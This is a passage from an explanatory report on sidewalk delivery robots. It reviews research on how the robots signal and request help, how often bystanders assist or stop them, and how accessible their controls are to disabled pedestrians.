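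A signal that shows what the robot is about to do could expose some of those other mistakes. If the robot in Tallinn had flashed a light and played a tone for two seconds before leaving the kerb, someone standing beside it would have had those two seconds to see that the crossing signal was red and block the robot while it was still on the pavement. Starship's 3,000 robots make 125,000 road crossings a day, or about 42 each, so the signal would delay each robot by less than a minute and a half a day. However, people who hear the tone before dozens of correct departures will probably stop listening to it.

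### Is speech rude, or just badly worded?

Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch (2024), in *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, compared three ways for a robot to ask for help: speaking, displaying a sad face and projecting a simple video game onto the ground. In virtual reality, each of their 24 participants met a Starship robot that needed them to move out of its way, press a crossing button for it or give it a push. To get a push, for example, the robot played the words "Please push me out of this spot", or projected a Pac-Man and some ghosts to chase in the direction it needed to go.

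Participants helped in 209 of the 216 encounters. That is far more often than anyone should expect on a street, since these people had volunteered for a study about robots. Of the seven refusals, two came from people who thought pushing the robot that spoke looked like too much effort. The other five involved the face or the game, and came from people who hadn't fully understood the request.

Of the 24 participants, 21 called speech clear, and participants rated it much clearer than the face or the game (p < 0.001 for each). But 16 said it was rude, and participants rated it less polite than the face (p = 0.04) or the game (p = 0.002). One participant feared that the robot might hurt someone who disobeyed it. People were most willing to help the robot that needed a push when it projected the game and least willing when it spoke.

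The p-values don't show how large these differences were. Kendall's W does this by measuring how far people agree when they rank several options, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. The formula is

W = χ²/(n(k − 1))

where χ² is the statistic from the study's Friedman test, n is the number of participants and k is the number of options. With 24 participants and three options, W comes to 0.57 for clarity, 0.14 for politeness and 0.15 for willingness to push the stuck robot. So participants largely agreed about which request was clearest, and much less about which was politest or made them readiest to help.

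Some of the rudeness probably came from the script, which would also seem rude if a person said it to strangers. The robot gave orders that began with "please" and told people in its way that it was going to be late.

In *Communicating Robotic Help Requests*, Westhoven and van der Grinten (2020) showed 139 people videos of a robot head asking for help and measured how much time they were willing to give it. When the head's eyes were neutral and its lights were off, "Please help me with ..." scored 0.63 points lower than the softer "It would be very nice if you could help me with ..." (confidence interval 0.25 to 1.01). Sad eyes reduced this gap to about 0.28 points, while a blue light blinking once a second doubled it to about 1.30. Designers therefore can't safely choose the words, the face and the lights separately.

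Boos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) also favour polite, clear requests in *Polite and Unambiguous Requests Facilitate Willingness to Help an Autonomous Delivery Robot*. But the wider research on polite robots is mixed. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* cites some studies in which people complied more with polite requests, and others on health treatments in which politeness made no difference.

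Specific requests for help seem more reliable than charming ones. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2018 review, describes a system by Knepper and colleagues that had a robot name exactly the help it needed. People preferred these requests to general ones, and the system made their help faster and more accurate. These people were working in a team with the robot, though, so they already wanted the job done.

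Polite requests also take longer to say. The clips of the robot head lasted between 10 and 15 seconds, depending on the wording. An extra five seconds is fine for a robot stuck in snow, but a robot travelling at 6 km/h covers more than 8 metres in that time. If a robot's software detects that its brakes have failed, the robot should play two or three blunt words, such as "Watch out!", because people don't mind bluntness in an urgent warning.

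Speech also has practical limits. Six of the Sydney participants worried that people in a noisy street or wearing headphones wouldn't hear it. Four said they might stop helping if they met a talking robot often. Nine liked being free to ignore the face or the game. *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025) applied this idea on the street with a peephole that let curious people discover a robot's problem for themselves.

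The game is hard to recommend for a real crossing, even though people enjoyed it. Two participants mistook the projections for advertisements. Four questioned why they had to press the crossing button repeatedly to finish the game when one press is normally enough. Yu and colleagues add that a projection may be hard to see in outdoor light and that a game could distract people from traffic.

Text is less intrusive than speech, and a written request on a flag was enough to get strangers to turn the cardboard Tweenbots in New York. But people have to be close to the robot and looking at it to read it. Someone with normal eyesight can only just make out letters 7 mm high from 5 metres away, and the words on a knee-high robot are far below eye level. Text is probably best as a second signal, after a light or sound has made somebody look, because it stays visible and people can reread it.

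### What do faces and lights add?

A displayed face often doesn't make clear what help a robot needs. Nine of the Sydney participants easily saw from the sad face that the robot needed help, but didn't know what kind. Others thought it had a flat battery or a malfunction. Participants also rated the robot as less competent when it looked sad than when it spoke (p = 0.01), and three felt manipulated. Five had trouble seeing the face from the side or while pushing from behind, so a person helping the robot could miss its grateful smile.

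Making a robot look human may do little to get it more help. *An insight into humans helping Robots* reports two surveys of German-speaking people, with 414 and 541 participants, in which a human-like appearance had no effect on how willing people said they were to help.

In an online experiment, flashing lights didn't make people more likely to say they would pick up a self-driving cargo bike that had fallen over. Kopka and Krause (2021), in *Can You Help Me?*, showed 233 people an animation of the bike with no lights, flashing yellow lights or flashing orange lights. Participants then rated the statement "I would pick the vehicle up" on a five-point scale. The average score was 0.03 points lower with yellow lights and 0.18 points lower with orange lights than with no lights, and neither difference was statistically significant. Scores for the two flashing rhythms differed by only 0.11 points,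 which wasn't significant either.

This is weaker evidence against lights than it seems. The participants were already looking at the bike, so the lights couldn't help them notice it, and a bike lying on the ground obviously needs picking up. A delivery robot stuck against a kerb looks much like one waiting to cross, so a light could help people tell that it is stuck.

Kopka and Krause recommend giving robots a voice because participants were more willing to help after hearing one. But everyone saw the lights first and heard the voice last, and the voice also explained the problem and told listeners they looked strong enough to help. The order or the compliment may explain some of the difference. An electronic voice and a child's voice scored almost identically, although many participants found the voice creepy or unsuitable.

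In the robot-head experiment, a steady green light raised willingness to help by 0.89 points compared with no light when the robot had neutral eyes and polite wording. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.10 to 1.68, because only about 20 people saw each version of the lights. Green is also an awkward choice for a help request because on most machines it means that everything is working, so people could feel more willing to help but think the robot doesn't need it.

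### Why can one sound be a warning, a greeting or a plea?

The pitch, volume and rhythm of a beep don't identify an object or an action, so listeners have to infer its meaning from the situation and from other machines they know. Two notes from behind someone on a narrow pavement sound like a warning to move. The same notes might seem like a greeting when a robot rolls up to a café table, or like a request for help when it is wedged against a step. Any of these interpretations may be wrong, because the robot could be signalling a low battery.

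Holm, Junge and colleagues (2022), in *What Will It Take to Help a Stuck Robot?*, tested beeps, a synthetic voice and movement on a mobile robot. The robot got the most help when it both moved and spoke, and much less when it beeped, kept still or stayed silent. People may have felt more empathy for the robot when it beeped, but they helped less, probably because the beep conveyed trouble without telling them what to do about it. Because the most effective signal combined voice and movement, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

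Movements can be just as ambiguous. For *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024), the Sydney team asked 17 people with relevant expertise, such as robotics researchers and interaction designers, to act out encounters between robots and pedestrians. The person playing the robot sat on a dolly inside a box walled with one-way film and could wave a pole, like the flagpole on a commercial robot. The robot players had secret instructions to get help and show gratitude for it, while the pedestrian players knew only their own destinations.

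People playing robots often waved the pole fast enough to make a noise. One tilted the box until it touched a pedestrian. Another spun round to show gratitude, and a pedestrian waved in response. In the experiment behind *Movement Acts in Breakdown Situations*, however, a mobile robot rotated to try to recover from a navigation problem. A bystander who sees a delivery robot spinning may therefore be unable to tell whether it is thanking someone or having trouble navigating.

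### How do people know that their help worked?

The virtual robot in the Sydney experiment never responded when people helped it. Five people who helped after a spoken request said this left them feeling neutral or unhappy, and one had expected a "thank you". The lack of a response also bothered five people who helped after seeing the sad face.

In the role-play, by contrast, one robot player hummed a cheerful tune after getting help, and the helper said the tune felt like a sign of having done "the right thing". Confirmation can also help before the person acts. One pedestrian player pointed at the crossing button and looked to the robot player for a sign that this was what it needed. A robot with a camera could in principle give such a sign, for example by playing "Yes, that button" when someone reaches for the button.

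After an emergency stop, the person who pressed the button needs to know that the motors are off and that the operator has received the alert. A steady light and a short spoken message could communicate both. The message should play only when the alert has gone through, or people may walk away from a robot that nobody is coming to fetch. A cheerful tune would be inappropriate, because the person may have just seen the robot knock someone down.

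### How far away should the signal start?

Song, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) measured how close people let a delivery robot come before they stepped aside in *No Need for Speed?*, a study from RWTH Aachen University. Participants saw no signal. The researchers measured this distance because they reasoned that a signal is useful only if people perceive it before they would have moved anyway.

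In the main part of the paper, 26 people stood in a corridor while a remotely driven robot approached them at seven speeds, from 1 to 7 miles per hour (1.6 to 11.3 km/h). Another experiment had 74 people watch videos of the robot and press a button when they would step aside. (The abstract gives smaller samples, of 11 and 48.) The researchers fitted a line to each set of results:

- Corridor: y = 0.93 + 0.53x
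- Video: y = 4.34 + 0.65x

Here x is the robot's speed in miles per hour and y is the distance in metres. At 6 km/h (about 3.7 miles per hour), people in the corridor would step aside when the robot was 2.9 metres away, while people watching the video would do so at 6.8 metres. Speed accounted for 34% of the variation in distance in the corridor and 22% in the videos, so individuals differed a lot.

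The two results differ partly because the set-ups differed. The camera in the videos moved towards the robot, while people in the corridor stood still beside an open door. Still, a company that based its signalling distance on the videos would have its robots start signalling more than twice as far away as one that used the corridor result.

People in the corridor stepped aside at a greater distance when the robot moved faster, but they still had less time before it would reach them. At 1 mile per hour they stepped aside when it was 1.48 metres away, a distance it would cover in 3.3 seconds. At 7 miles per hour they stepped aside at 4.56 metres, which it would cover in 1.5 seconds. A robot that starts signalling at the distance given by the formula therefore gives people less time the faster it goes.

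The signal has to start earlier than that, because people need time to notice and understand it. If this takes 2 seconds, a robot moving at 6 km/h travels another 3.3 metres, so the signal should start about 6.2 metres away. People need even more warning if they are supposed to stop the robot instead of dodging it. But Song and colleagues caution that people may miss or misread a signal if the robot is too far away, and they leave the maximum distance for later research.

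Bigger robots may need to signal from farther away. *Interaction Spaces Between Human and Mobile Autonomous Systems*, a project summary from DFG, Germany's main research funder, reports that a robot's size and speed both affected how close people were comfortable letting it come. The effects were consistent across two virtual reality experiments, two laboratory experiments and one field experiment, though the field experiment took place in a university building rather than on a street.

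A robot that moves slowly as a precaution may look as if it needs help. Four people in the Aachen research thought the slowest robots seemed to have a system error.

### What happens on a real street?

The clearest street evidence about spoken requests comes from *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, whose researchers spent a week in each of two Seoul districts. The commercial robots there played either a car horn or the polite recorded message in the study's title. People gave way, but pedestrians in England did so without being asked, so this doesn't show that either sound made a difference. The researchers didn't compare the two sounds or count how people responded to each.

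The robots sounded their horns only when a person was in the way. They made no sound when a banner, a delivery box, a dog or another delivery robot blocked the path. This may suit the company, since honking won't move a banner. But a passer-by could move the banner in a few seconds, and the robots didn't use sound to signal that they needed help.

The horn also sounded most at lunchtime, when people had the least patience for it. The robots kept stopping and honking on crowded pavements, and office workers on their way to eat complained that the robots were in the way. A sound that people hear every few minutes, nearly always for a trivial reason, is a poor choice for warning them that a robot has lost control.

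In *Designing help-seeking strategies and affordances for non-humanoid robots in public spaces*, a master's thesis from Delft, Molenaar (2026) tested a robot that signalled for help in a public space and found that 12% of random bystanders were willing and able to help it. Participants in the Sydney experiment helped in 97% of encounters. The robots and tasks were different, so the gap doesn't show the exact effect of leaving the laboratory, but it is large enough to make ratings from headsets and online videos a bad guide to how many strangers will help.

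### What would a shared set of signals have to fix?

People can learn a code of lights and tones only if every robot uses the same one. If a flashing orange light means "stuck" on one company's robots and "about to turn" on another's, someone who has learned the first code may walk up to help the second robot just as it turns. Shared signals would also let people apply what they learned in one city to robots in another. The draft standard ISO 4448 is one attempt to define such signals.

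The first thing to agree on is which states deserve a signal. These five would cover most of the accidents and breakdowns described so far:

| State | What people nearby should do | What they must not mistake it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting for someone to pass | Walk on | Stuck |
| About to move off | Keep clear, or block it if it shouldn't go | Thanks |
| Stuck and safe to touch | Push it or clear its path | An emergency |
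| Moving with a serious fault | Get clear, and stop it only if that is safe | A polite request |
| Emergency stop pressed | Leave it off until the operator responds | Ready to drive |

Each state then needs a colour, a flashing rhythm and a sound that differ from those of the other four states, and a short phrase in the local language. Companies would have to agree on how loud the sound is and how many seconds before a movement it starts. They would also need a rule about when robots stay silent, or the streets will get too noisy. Every message should use both light and sound, since some people can't see the light or can't hear the sound.

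Orange seems a sensible colour for a status light that means "stuck". Emergency stop buttons are marked in red on yellow, so a red light next to one could make the button harder to pick out, and green suggests that nothing is wrong. In earlier research that Kopka and Krause review, people with little affinity for technology thought red, orange and yellow equally good at showing a need for help, while more experienced people preferred orange. Kopka and Krause's own results suggest that orange won't persuade anybody to help, but the light would only need to show that the robot is stuck, and the robot can use words to ask for help.

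Companies could agree now on the list of states that robots should signal, because the meanings are less likely to change than the hardware. They could then settle the colours and tones after testing them on a busy street, with moving robots and people looking at their phones. Waiting is reasonable because a standard could lock in signals that work on a screen but fail on a pavement, and could stop a company from trying something better.

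## Do passers-by step in when a robot needs them?

Some passers-by will free a stuck robot, but most walk past, often without noticing it. Researchers know much less about whether passers-by would stop a moving robot to protect someone, because studies have mainly used stationary robots that endangered nobody.

### Has anyone counted presses of the stop button?

There appears to be no published count of passers-by pressing a delivery robot's stop button. The closest figures come from Haneda Innovation City, a development of offices and restaurants near Tokyo's Haneda airport. On 17 weekdays in December 2023 and January 2024, robots there carried food and drink from a café and a bar to office workers. The trial's organisers logged 173 incidents, and 71 of these were presses of a robot's emergency stop button, according to the Haneda Zone 1 Smart City Promotion Council's *スマートシティ実装化支援事業 報告書*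 (2024). Operators made all 71 presses:

| Why the operator pressed the button | Presses |
| --- | --- |
| To correct a running robot's position | 37 |
| The robot could not continue its task | 19 |
| To prepare the robots or put them away | 7 |
| The robot was about to touch an obstacle | 5 |
| To get the robot out of the rain | 3 |

The people who knew these robots best pressed the stop button about four times a day, or roughly once for every hour of service. Only 7% of the presses were to avoid hitting something. They mostly used the button to keep the deliveries going.

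No passers-by pressed the button, but this doesn't show that they would have refused to. Staff were on hand to deal with trouble, and the council doesn't report how many people passed the robots or saw one do something dangerous. The control system raised an alert whenever someone pressed a button, so a company with a similar system already has most of the data needed for a proper count. It would only have to record who pressed the button and why.

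PwC Consulting (2022) asked Japanese companies about the risks of delivery robots in a survey for the economy ministry, *自動配送ロボットの社会実装及びサービス向上に資するルール形成等に関する調査*. The resulting list of things that could go wrong on a crossing includes both breakdowns and someone pressing the emergency stop button.

### How often did people help the robot in Sydney?

The most useful measurement of help from strangers comes from *Peek into the ‘White-Box’*, the field study of a robot with a peephole. The researchers built a white robot about the size of a Starship delivery robot, put an "on delivery" sign on it and drove it up to a puddle with leaves in it. Reflections from water can confuse a computer vision system, so the robot stopped as if it couldn't tell whether to go on, although the puddle was safe to cross.

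A pair of lenses like binoculars then flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the puddle with a coloured overlay, a short explanation and a request for help, and could answer out loud. In this Wizard of Oz study, one researcher drove the robot, another listened over a video call and chose on-screen replies such as "Thank you", and a third observed and interviewed people. After someone had helped, the driver took the robot back to its starting point and waited, so that the next people to arrive would not have seen what happened.

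The team left out any spoken request because it didn't want people to feel obliged to help. The results therefore show how people respond to a weak invitation, and a spoken request might have brought more help.

The robot spent 15.5 hours at three places on a university campus, and people helped it 29 times. In 23 cases they told it to carry on, with words such as "Yeah, just keep going". Four people cleared the path and two pushed the robot forward. The team interviewed 24 people who had engaged with the robot and 21 who had noticed it and left.

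To work out a rate, one also needs to know how many people walked past. The team estimated the foot traffic at 7.3 people a minute outside a faculty building, 28.2 on the main path from public transport and 5 in a courtyard. Multiplying by the time spent at each place gives

(7.3 × 6.5 + 28.2 × 5.5 + 5 × 3.5) × 60 ≈ 13,200 passages

and 29 interventions in 13,200 passages is one in 455, or 0.2%.

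| Place | What the robot had | Hours | Passages | Interventions | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faculty building | Peephole | 3.5 | 1,530 | 8 | 1 in 190 |
| Faculty building | Peephole and flag | 3 | 1,310 | 6 | 1 in 220 |
| Main path | Peephole and flag | 2.5 | 4,230 | 4 | 1 in 1,060 |
| Main path | Peephole, flag and beep | 3 | 5,080 | 6 | 1 in 850 |
| Courtyard | Peephole and flag | 3.5 | 1,050 | 5 | 1 in 210 |

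The foot traffic used as the denominator is a rough estimate. It comes from only 15 minutes of video at each place, and a campus path can be packed between lectures and almost empty during them. It also counts someone who walked past twice as two people.

Some of those people had no chance to help, because the robot was returning to the start or the researchers were busy with an interview. If we guess that each intervention took the robot out of use for ten minutes, the rate rises to about one in 310.

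### What share of the people who noticed it helped?

The 0.2% is a share of everyone who passed, and most of them never noticed the robot. The share among people who did notice must be at least twice as high, but nobody counted those people. If one passer-by in ten noticed the robot, about 2% of those who noticed helped, and if one in fifty noticed, 11% of them helped.

The interviews included 24 people who had helped and 21 who had not, but these numbers don't show what share of passers-by helped. The researchers chose whom to approach, so the numbers reflect their choices as much as the crowd's behaviour.

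Groups make the rate harder to interpret. Of the 29 interventions, 12 involved one person and 17 involved a group. The foot traffic count includes every member of a group, but a group's intervention counts only once. If the groups had three members on average, 63 people took part, or one in 210 passers-by. But if only one of the three spoke to the robot while the other two laughed, it isn't clear that all three should count as helpers.

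The choice of denominator probably explains much of the difference between this study and others. The Sydney paper cites an experiment by Weiss and colleagues in which a robot asked about 100 passers-by for directions and 36 gave them. Everyone it approached knew that it needed help, because it had spoken to them. Molenaar's 12%, from the Delft thesis, is a share of "random bystanders". That description is closer to the group behind the Sydney figure, but the people in the two groups may not have come to notice the robot in the same way.

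The Sydney researchers also argue that hardly anyone who looked through the peephole then gave up, but their paper is inconsistent about this. They write in one place that two of the 29 looked and left without helping, and in another that those two helped without looking. They counted an interaction only when somebody assisted the robot, so their count can't show how many people looked and walked off.

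For a company with a stuck robot, the time until help arrives may matter more than the share of people who help. The interventions in Sydney came about 32 minutes apart on average, or 22 minutes if ten minutes of each gap are subtracted for interviewing and resetting. The busiest path had more than five times the courtyard's foot traffic but only slightly more interventions per hour (1.8 against 1.4). A half-hour wait is tolerable for a robot stuck beside a puddle, but the robot on the railway in Miami had only about 15 minutes.

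### Did the flag and the beep make a difference?

The team added the flag and the beep because few people were stopping. The flag stood on a motorised pole that could wave, turn as if searching, and nod towards someone. The beep had two notes, the second lower than the first, a pattern that listeners tend to hear as negative.

Neither the flag nor the beep clearly increased the number of people who helped. Foot traffic differed so much between the two places that the fair comparison is within each one. Outside the faculty building, the robot had the flag for 3 of its 6.5 hours, so six or seven of the 14 interventions would be expected in that time if the flag had no effect, and six happened. On the main path, it had the beep for 3 of its 5.5 hours, so five or six of the ten interventions would be expected then by chance, and six happened. These numbers rule out a dramatic effect but are too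 small to rule out a moderate one.

The beep did make more people look, including some who had been absorbed in their phones. No one took the waving flag as a request for help until the team added the beep. But nine of 12 people who said the flag or the beep had attracted them understood it only as a way of getting attention.

### Why did people walk past?

Of the 21 people who noticed the robot and left, nine hadn't realised that it needed help. Two people mistook the waving flag for a greeting, and three thought the beep was just meant to attract attention, for example to warn people not to bump into the robot. Another three of the 21 were in a hurry.

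The remaining nine understood that the robot was in difficulty but didn't help. Five of them said it was somebody else's property, so they weren't meant to interfere with it. One interviewee thought it would be "rude to touch it". Two worried about breaking something that looked expensive. Three felt unqualified and thought the robot might need a professional. One person assumed that the waving flag was calling university staff.

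Other passers-by looked around for whoever was in charge. One explained that the robot seemed to be part of a test. This was a reasonable guess, since the researchers were hiding nearby, and people had spotted them during the pilot run. On an ordinary street, passers-by can't know whether anyone in charge is nearby, and there may be nobody.

These answers may not be fully candid, because it is easier to tell a researcher "I didn't realise it needed help" than "I couldn't be bothered". They also come from only 21 people on one campus, so they can't show how common each reason is elsewhere.

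Still, the reasons suggest different remedies. A clearer request could help the people who didn't understand, but it would do little for those who thought they had no right to touch the robot. They need permission, which a printed instruction beside a stop button could give, along with assurance that pressing the button won't damage the robot.

People also treated each other's interest as permission to look. One group stopped, discussed the robot and was about to leave when a second group noticed it. The two groups talked, then looked through the peephole together. Someone else changed course to look after seeing other people looking. This works well for a robot that can wait, but if a robot is about to hit someone, a hesitant person has no time to see what everyone else does.

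### What did people do for robots in Pittsburgh and Tallinn?

The Sydney robot's trouble was staged, but robots in Pittsburgh really did get stuck during a city trial of Kiwibots in the second half of 2021. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2023) reports on 25 hours of observation during that trial. The robots weighed only 34 pounds (15 kg), so one person could lift them. The observers didn't count everyone who passed, so we can't calculate what share of people stepped in, but their notes describe in detail what people did.

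One woman found a robot with its front wheel stuck at the edge of the pavement. She approached it cautiously and bent down to inspect the wheels. After about a minute she spoke to it softly, lifted it out, patted it and walked on smiling. A man who found another stuck robot photographed his dog with it and left it where it was.

On 5 November, a vacuum hose lay across the pavement between a shop and a van. A robot rolled up to it, turned round, came back and tried again. A woman watching from inside the shop told the observer she thought it was stuck, but she did nothing. A construction worker saw a robot approaching the same hose, lifted the hose and let the robot roll underneath. The woman understood the problem about as well as he did, so understanding alone can't explain why only he acted. He was standing beside the hose and could see that lifting it would be enough.

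Later in the month, a robot caught in a grate played a siren and displayed "HELP ME". A woman talking on her phone walked straight over, read the screen and freed the robot. Even she was cautious, touching it only with the toe of her boot and then jumping away. Weinberg and colleagues think the message made her act more directly, which is plausible, though one case isn't enough to establish it.

The worry about property came up in Pittsburgh too. When a child reached for a robot, the mother said, "Don't touch it, it's not ours." A painter had a different reason to keep away. The robots had cameras, so somebody would know if he touched one. Cameras might deter both vandals and people who want to pull a robot away from a kerb.

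In Tallinn, Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss observed delivery robots for four days in winter. Heavy snow left many of them stuck, and pedestrians freed some, according to Weinberg and colleagues. Some people on social media objected to doing the company's work for free. Snow makes helping easy because the robot needs a push, like a car stuck in a drift, and is unlikely to hit anyone while it can't move. But we can't tell whether helping was normal or rare without knowing how many people walked past the stuck robots.

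### Do people think they ought to help a robot?

In *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?*, Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) asked 210 American adults online how far people were obliged to help. Participants watched animated videos of a city in 2050, where robots and pedestrians shared the streets. The helper in the videos warned of an approaching car, told others that a road was closed or picked up misplaced litter. One group saw people help people, another saw people help robots, and a third saw robots help people.

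Participants rated each kind of help before and after watching it happen, on a scale from −10 (prohibited) through 0 (allowed) and 5 (encouraged) to 10 (required). They then watched similar scenes from a pedestrian's point of view and rated their own duty to help.

| What the group watched | Rating of that kind of help, before | After | Own duty to help a robot | Own duty to help a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
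| People helping people | 4.01 | 6.99 | 1.58 | 4.49 |
| People helping robots | 3.19 | 4.72 | 2.23 | 4.58 |
| Robots helping people | 2.58 | 4.18 | 4.31 | 4.51 |

On average, participants thought that helping a robot was somewhere between allowed and encouraged. After watching people help robots, they rated this behaviour at 4.72 for pedestrians in general, but their own duty to do it at only 2.23 (middle row). They seem to have expected more of other people than of themselves, although the final videos showed different scenes, which may account for some of the gap.

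Participants felt a much stronger duty to help robots after watching robots help people, which Chi and colleagues attribute to reciprocity. A delivery company could try to use this, for instance by having its robots warn pedestrians about cars. But the experiment measured ratings immediately after a few videos, so it doesn't show that people would act differently on a street or still feel the same way a week later.

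Two of the scenes come fairly close to correcting a robot, because warning it about a car or a closed road means telling it not to go where it is going. However, the published averages combine those scenes with the litter, so they don't show whether people felt a stronger duty when there was danger. The warnings were also for the robot's own benefit, so nobody had to decide whether to stop a robot for the sake of a third person.

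### Do people use other public stop controls?

Escalators are a limited comparison. In the Boston case, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes, but one incident can't show how often bystanders step in. Estimating that would also require knowing how often someone was in danger on an escalator and nobody pressed the button.

An escalator is also an easier case than a robot, because its button stays in one place and a trapped person makes the danger obvious. A train's passenger alarm is similarly fixed in place, and passengers can read its printed instructions before anything goes wrong. If people need two minutes under those conditions, they will probably do worse with an unfamiliar button on a moving robot.

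### Does helping a stuck robot predict stopping a moving one?

To test this properly, researchers would have to observe the same people, or at least similar people, in both situations, and none of these studies did. The table lists the two kinds of evidence separately.

| Place | Helped a robot that was stuck or waiting | Stopped a moving robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sydney | 29 times | Not tested |
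| Pittsburgh | Several passers-by | Children, out of curiosity |
| Tallinn | Some pedestrians | None reported |
| Haneda | Not reported for passers-by | Staff, five times to avoid hitting an obstacle |
| Jersey City | Not applicable | One bystander, after the robot had hit a cyclist |

Two boys in Pittsburgh handled both a stationary robot and a moving one within a few minutes. They found the first backed up against a wall, decided it was stuck or "dead", and pushed and pulled it about two feet. Then they ran to a second robot that was coming towards them. It stopped as they got close, and they pressed their hands against it and asked whether it could hear them. They weren't trying to prevent an accident, so this shows only that children who aren't afraid to touch a robot will also touch a moving one.

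There is some reason to expect a connection between helping a stuck robot and stepping in during an emergency. Anyone who has lifted a robot out of a hole has noticed it, approached it, and got over the feeling that it is somebody else's property, all of which would also be useful in an emergency.

But the motives are different. Some people in Sydney felt sorry for the robot, while others thought they were helping it learn or worried that somebody's delivery would be late. Somebody who wants the delivery to arrive has a reason not to interrupt the robot. Most of the Sydney helpers looked at the path first and then told the robot to keep going. That was fine at a puddle, but telling the robot to keep going is what went wrong at the police tape in Los Angeles.

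Helping a robot may make people trust it more. Ten of the people interviewed in Sydney said they trusted the robot more after it showed uncertainty and asked for help, and only one trusted it less. That trust may be misplaced when the software makes a mistake it doesn't detect.

The biggest difference is probably how much time people had. The woman who lifted the robot in Pittsburgh studied it for about a minute first. In most of the collisions described earlier, people had only a second or two, too little to bend down, read a screen and think about whose property the robot is.

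However, nobody was in danger from the puddle. People who ignore a hesitating robot might well grab one that was rolling towards a small child, and the bystander in Jersey City did stop a robot after somebody was hurt. So the 0.2% from Sydney doesn't set an upper or lower limit on how many people would step in during an emergency. It would be a mistake to use either that figure or the fact that people dig robots out of the snow to tell a regulator whether the public will stop dangerous robots.

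An experiment could settle some of this without putting anyone at risk. Researchers could fit a robot with a clearly labelled stop button and test two situations at the same place on alternate days. In one, the robot would be stuck against a kerb. In the other, it would roll slowly towards an open trench, with a hidden driver ready to stop it at the edge. Cameras would record who looked at the robot, who moved towards it, and who pressed the button or stood in its way. Researchers could then calculate what share of the people who noticed the robot stepped in. The difference between the two situations would show how useful the helpfulness of passers-by is as a safety measure.

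## Can disabled people use these controls and signals?

Every way of stopping or correcting a robot requires some physical ability, such as seeing a red button or moving aside quickly. People without that ability have fewer options, but a badly placed robot often causes them the most trouble.

| Control or signal | What it requires | Who may be unable to use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop button | Seeing, reaching and pressing it | Blind people, wheelchair users, people with weak hands |
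| Coloured light | Seeing it and telling colours apart | Blind and colour-blind people |
| Tone or spoken message | Hearing it over traffic | Deaf people |
| Standing in the way | Getting ahead of the robot, and jumping aside if it doesn't stop | Wheelchair users, people who walk slowly |
| Pushing | Bracing against 35 kg or more | Wheelchair users, frail people |
| Voice command | Speaking in a way the software recognises | People with speech impairments |
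| Phone call | Reading a number, holding a phone, hearing the answer | Blind people, deaf people, anyone who needs both hands to move |

### What did people with mobility disabilities ask for?

For *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities about robots on the pavement. Twelve used wheelchairs, and five had quadriplegia, which usually limits use of the hands as well as the legs. In video calls of 60 to 80 minutes, the researchers showed them a delivery robot at work and pictures of six ways to control one: voice, gestures, an app, physical buttons, a touchpad and a wheelchair's joystick.

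The researchers also interviewed eight people who study or build robots, half in universities and half in industry. They then held four 90-minute workshops, each pairing a disabled person with a roboticist to design a public robot.

All 15 disabled participants worried about running out of space. One wheelchair user imagined having to drop off the kerb to get round a robot, and asked if there was "any way to make [the robot] move away". Another said a wheelchair could sink into the grass beside the pavement after rain. Even so, 12 of the 15 were interested in using a delivery robot.

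Several wanted a button or voice command that would send a robot off the pavement. One suggested an emergency button that would make a robot in trouble drive itself somewhere safer rather than stop where it was.

Voice and touchpads were the most popular ways to give such a command among participants. People who preferred voice liked not having to interrupt what they were doing, but one man expected voice control to fail with some accents and wanted a screen instead. Two participants liked buttons for their simplicity, and two preferred an app. A cane user in one of the workshops couldn't use a phone while walking, so her team added a smartwatch control.

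Nobody in the study tried the controls on a real robot, so these are opinions about imagined encounters. Han and colleagues note that people in other research seldom wanted to start a conversation with a robot. The workshop teams also designed a cargo carrier, a grocery fetcher, a crossing guide and a snow plough, so some of their requests concern a robot that works for the person beside it rather than one passing by.

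### Where did the roboticists disagree?

The clearest dispute was about the height of the controls. The cane user, whom the paper calls Lily, wanted a robot that could change its height, because bending down or stretching up to press a button might throw her off balance. Her partner, a researcher, worried that a robot changing shape might terrify other people, such as the elderly. Lily accepted that it might, but she insisted on the feature and it became a main part of the design. (The researcher was 26, and the oldest of the 15 interviewees was 52, so the study has little to offer on what old people themselves want.)

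A fixed button at a suitable height on the delivery robot would avoid this argument. The U.S. Access Board requires push buttons at pedestrian crossings to be within reach of someone in a wheelchair. A button 90 cm to 1 metre above the ground would probably suit both a seated person and someone who can't bend. Starship's robots are so low that the button would have to be on a mast.

The roboticists also disagreed about relying on bystanders. One suggested that a broken robot should apologise and guide people through fixing it. A safety engineer questioned how much human intervention would achieve if a robot were about to run into a toddler, and wanted strict regulation, including product recalls. The engineer is probably right to doubt that intervention would help in that case, but the objection doesn't apply to a robot that is blocking someone's way.

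The four roboticists who worked in industry said companies often overlook accessibility. One described a company that always did "high impact, low effort" tasks first. If a company measures impact by the number of people affected, a control for wheelchair users ranks near the bottom. All eight roboticists still wanted disabled people to take part early, and several had found that accessibility is harder to add later.

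### Can blind and deaf pedestrians tell what a robot is doing?

For *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me*, Bhat and Zhao (2022) interviewed 17 people who were blind or had low vision, six of whom had come across delivery robots on the pavement. Thomas, 79, heard something through the traffic in San Francisco, and then his cane touched a moving object. He thought the robot had stopped because of the cane, but he wasn't sure, and he had to feel it with his hand to work out what it was.

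Blind people can't yet count on robots to stop when a cane touches them. If robots did so reliably, many blind people could use the canes they already carry as stop controls. Two participants feared that a robot would break their cane, which one of them considered a bigger problem than being hurt. Another had heard of guide dogs and robots each waiting for the other to move, much as Girma described.

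The study's evidence about buttons comes from robot vacuum cleaners, whose flat buttons five participants had trouble telling apart by touch. Some gave up on the machines after several tries. A stop button on a delivery robot would be even harder to find, because the robot is unfamiliar and may be moving. A raised button in the same place on every model would help. Japan's rule for making the button easy to identify covers only its colour.

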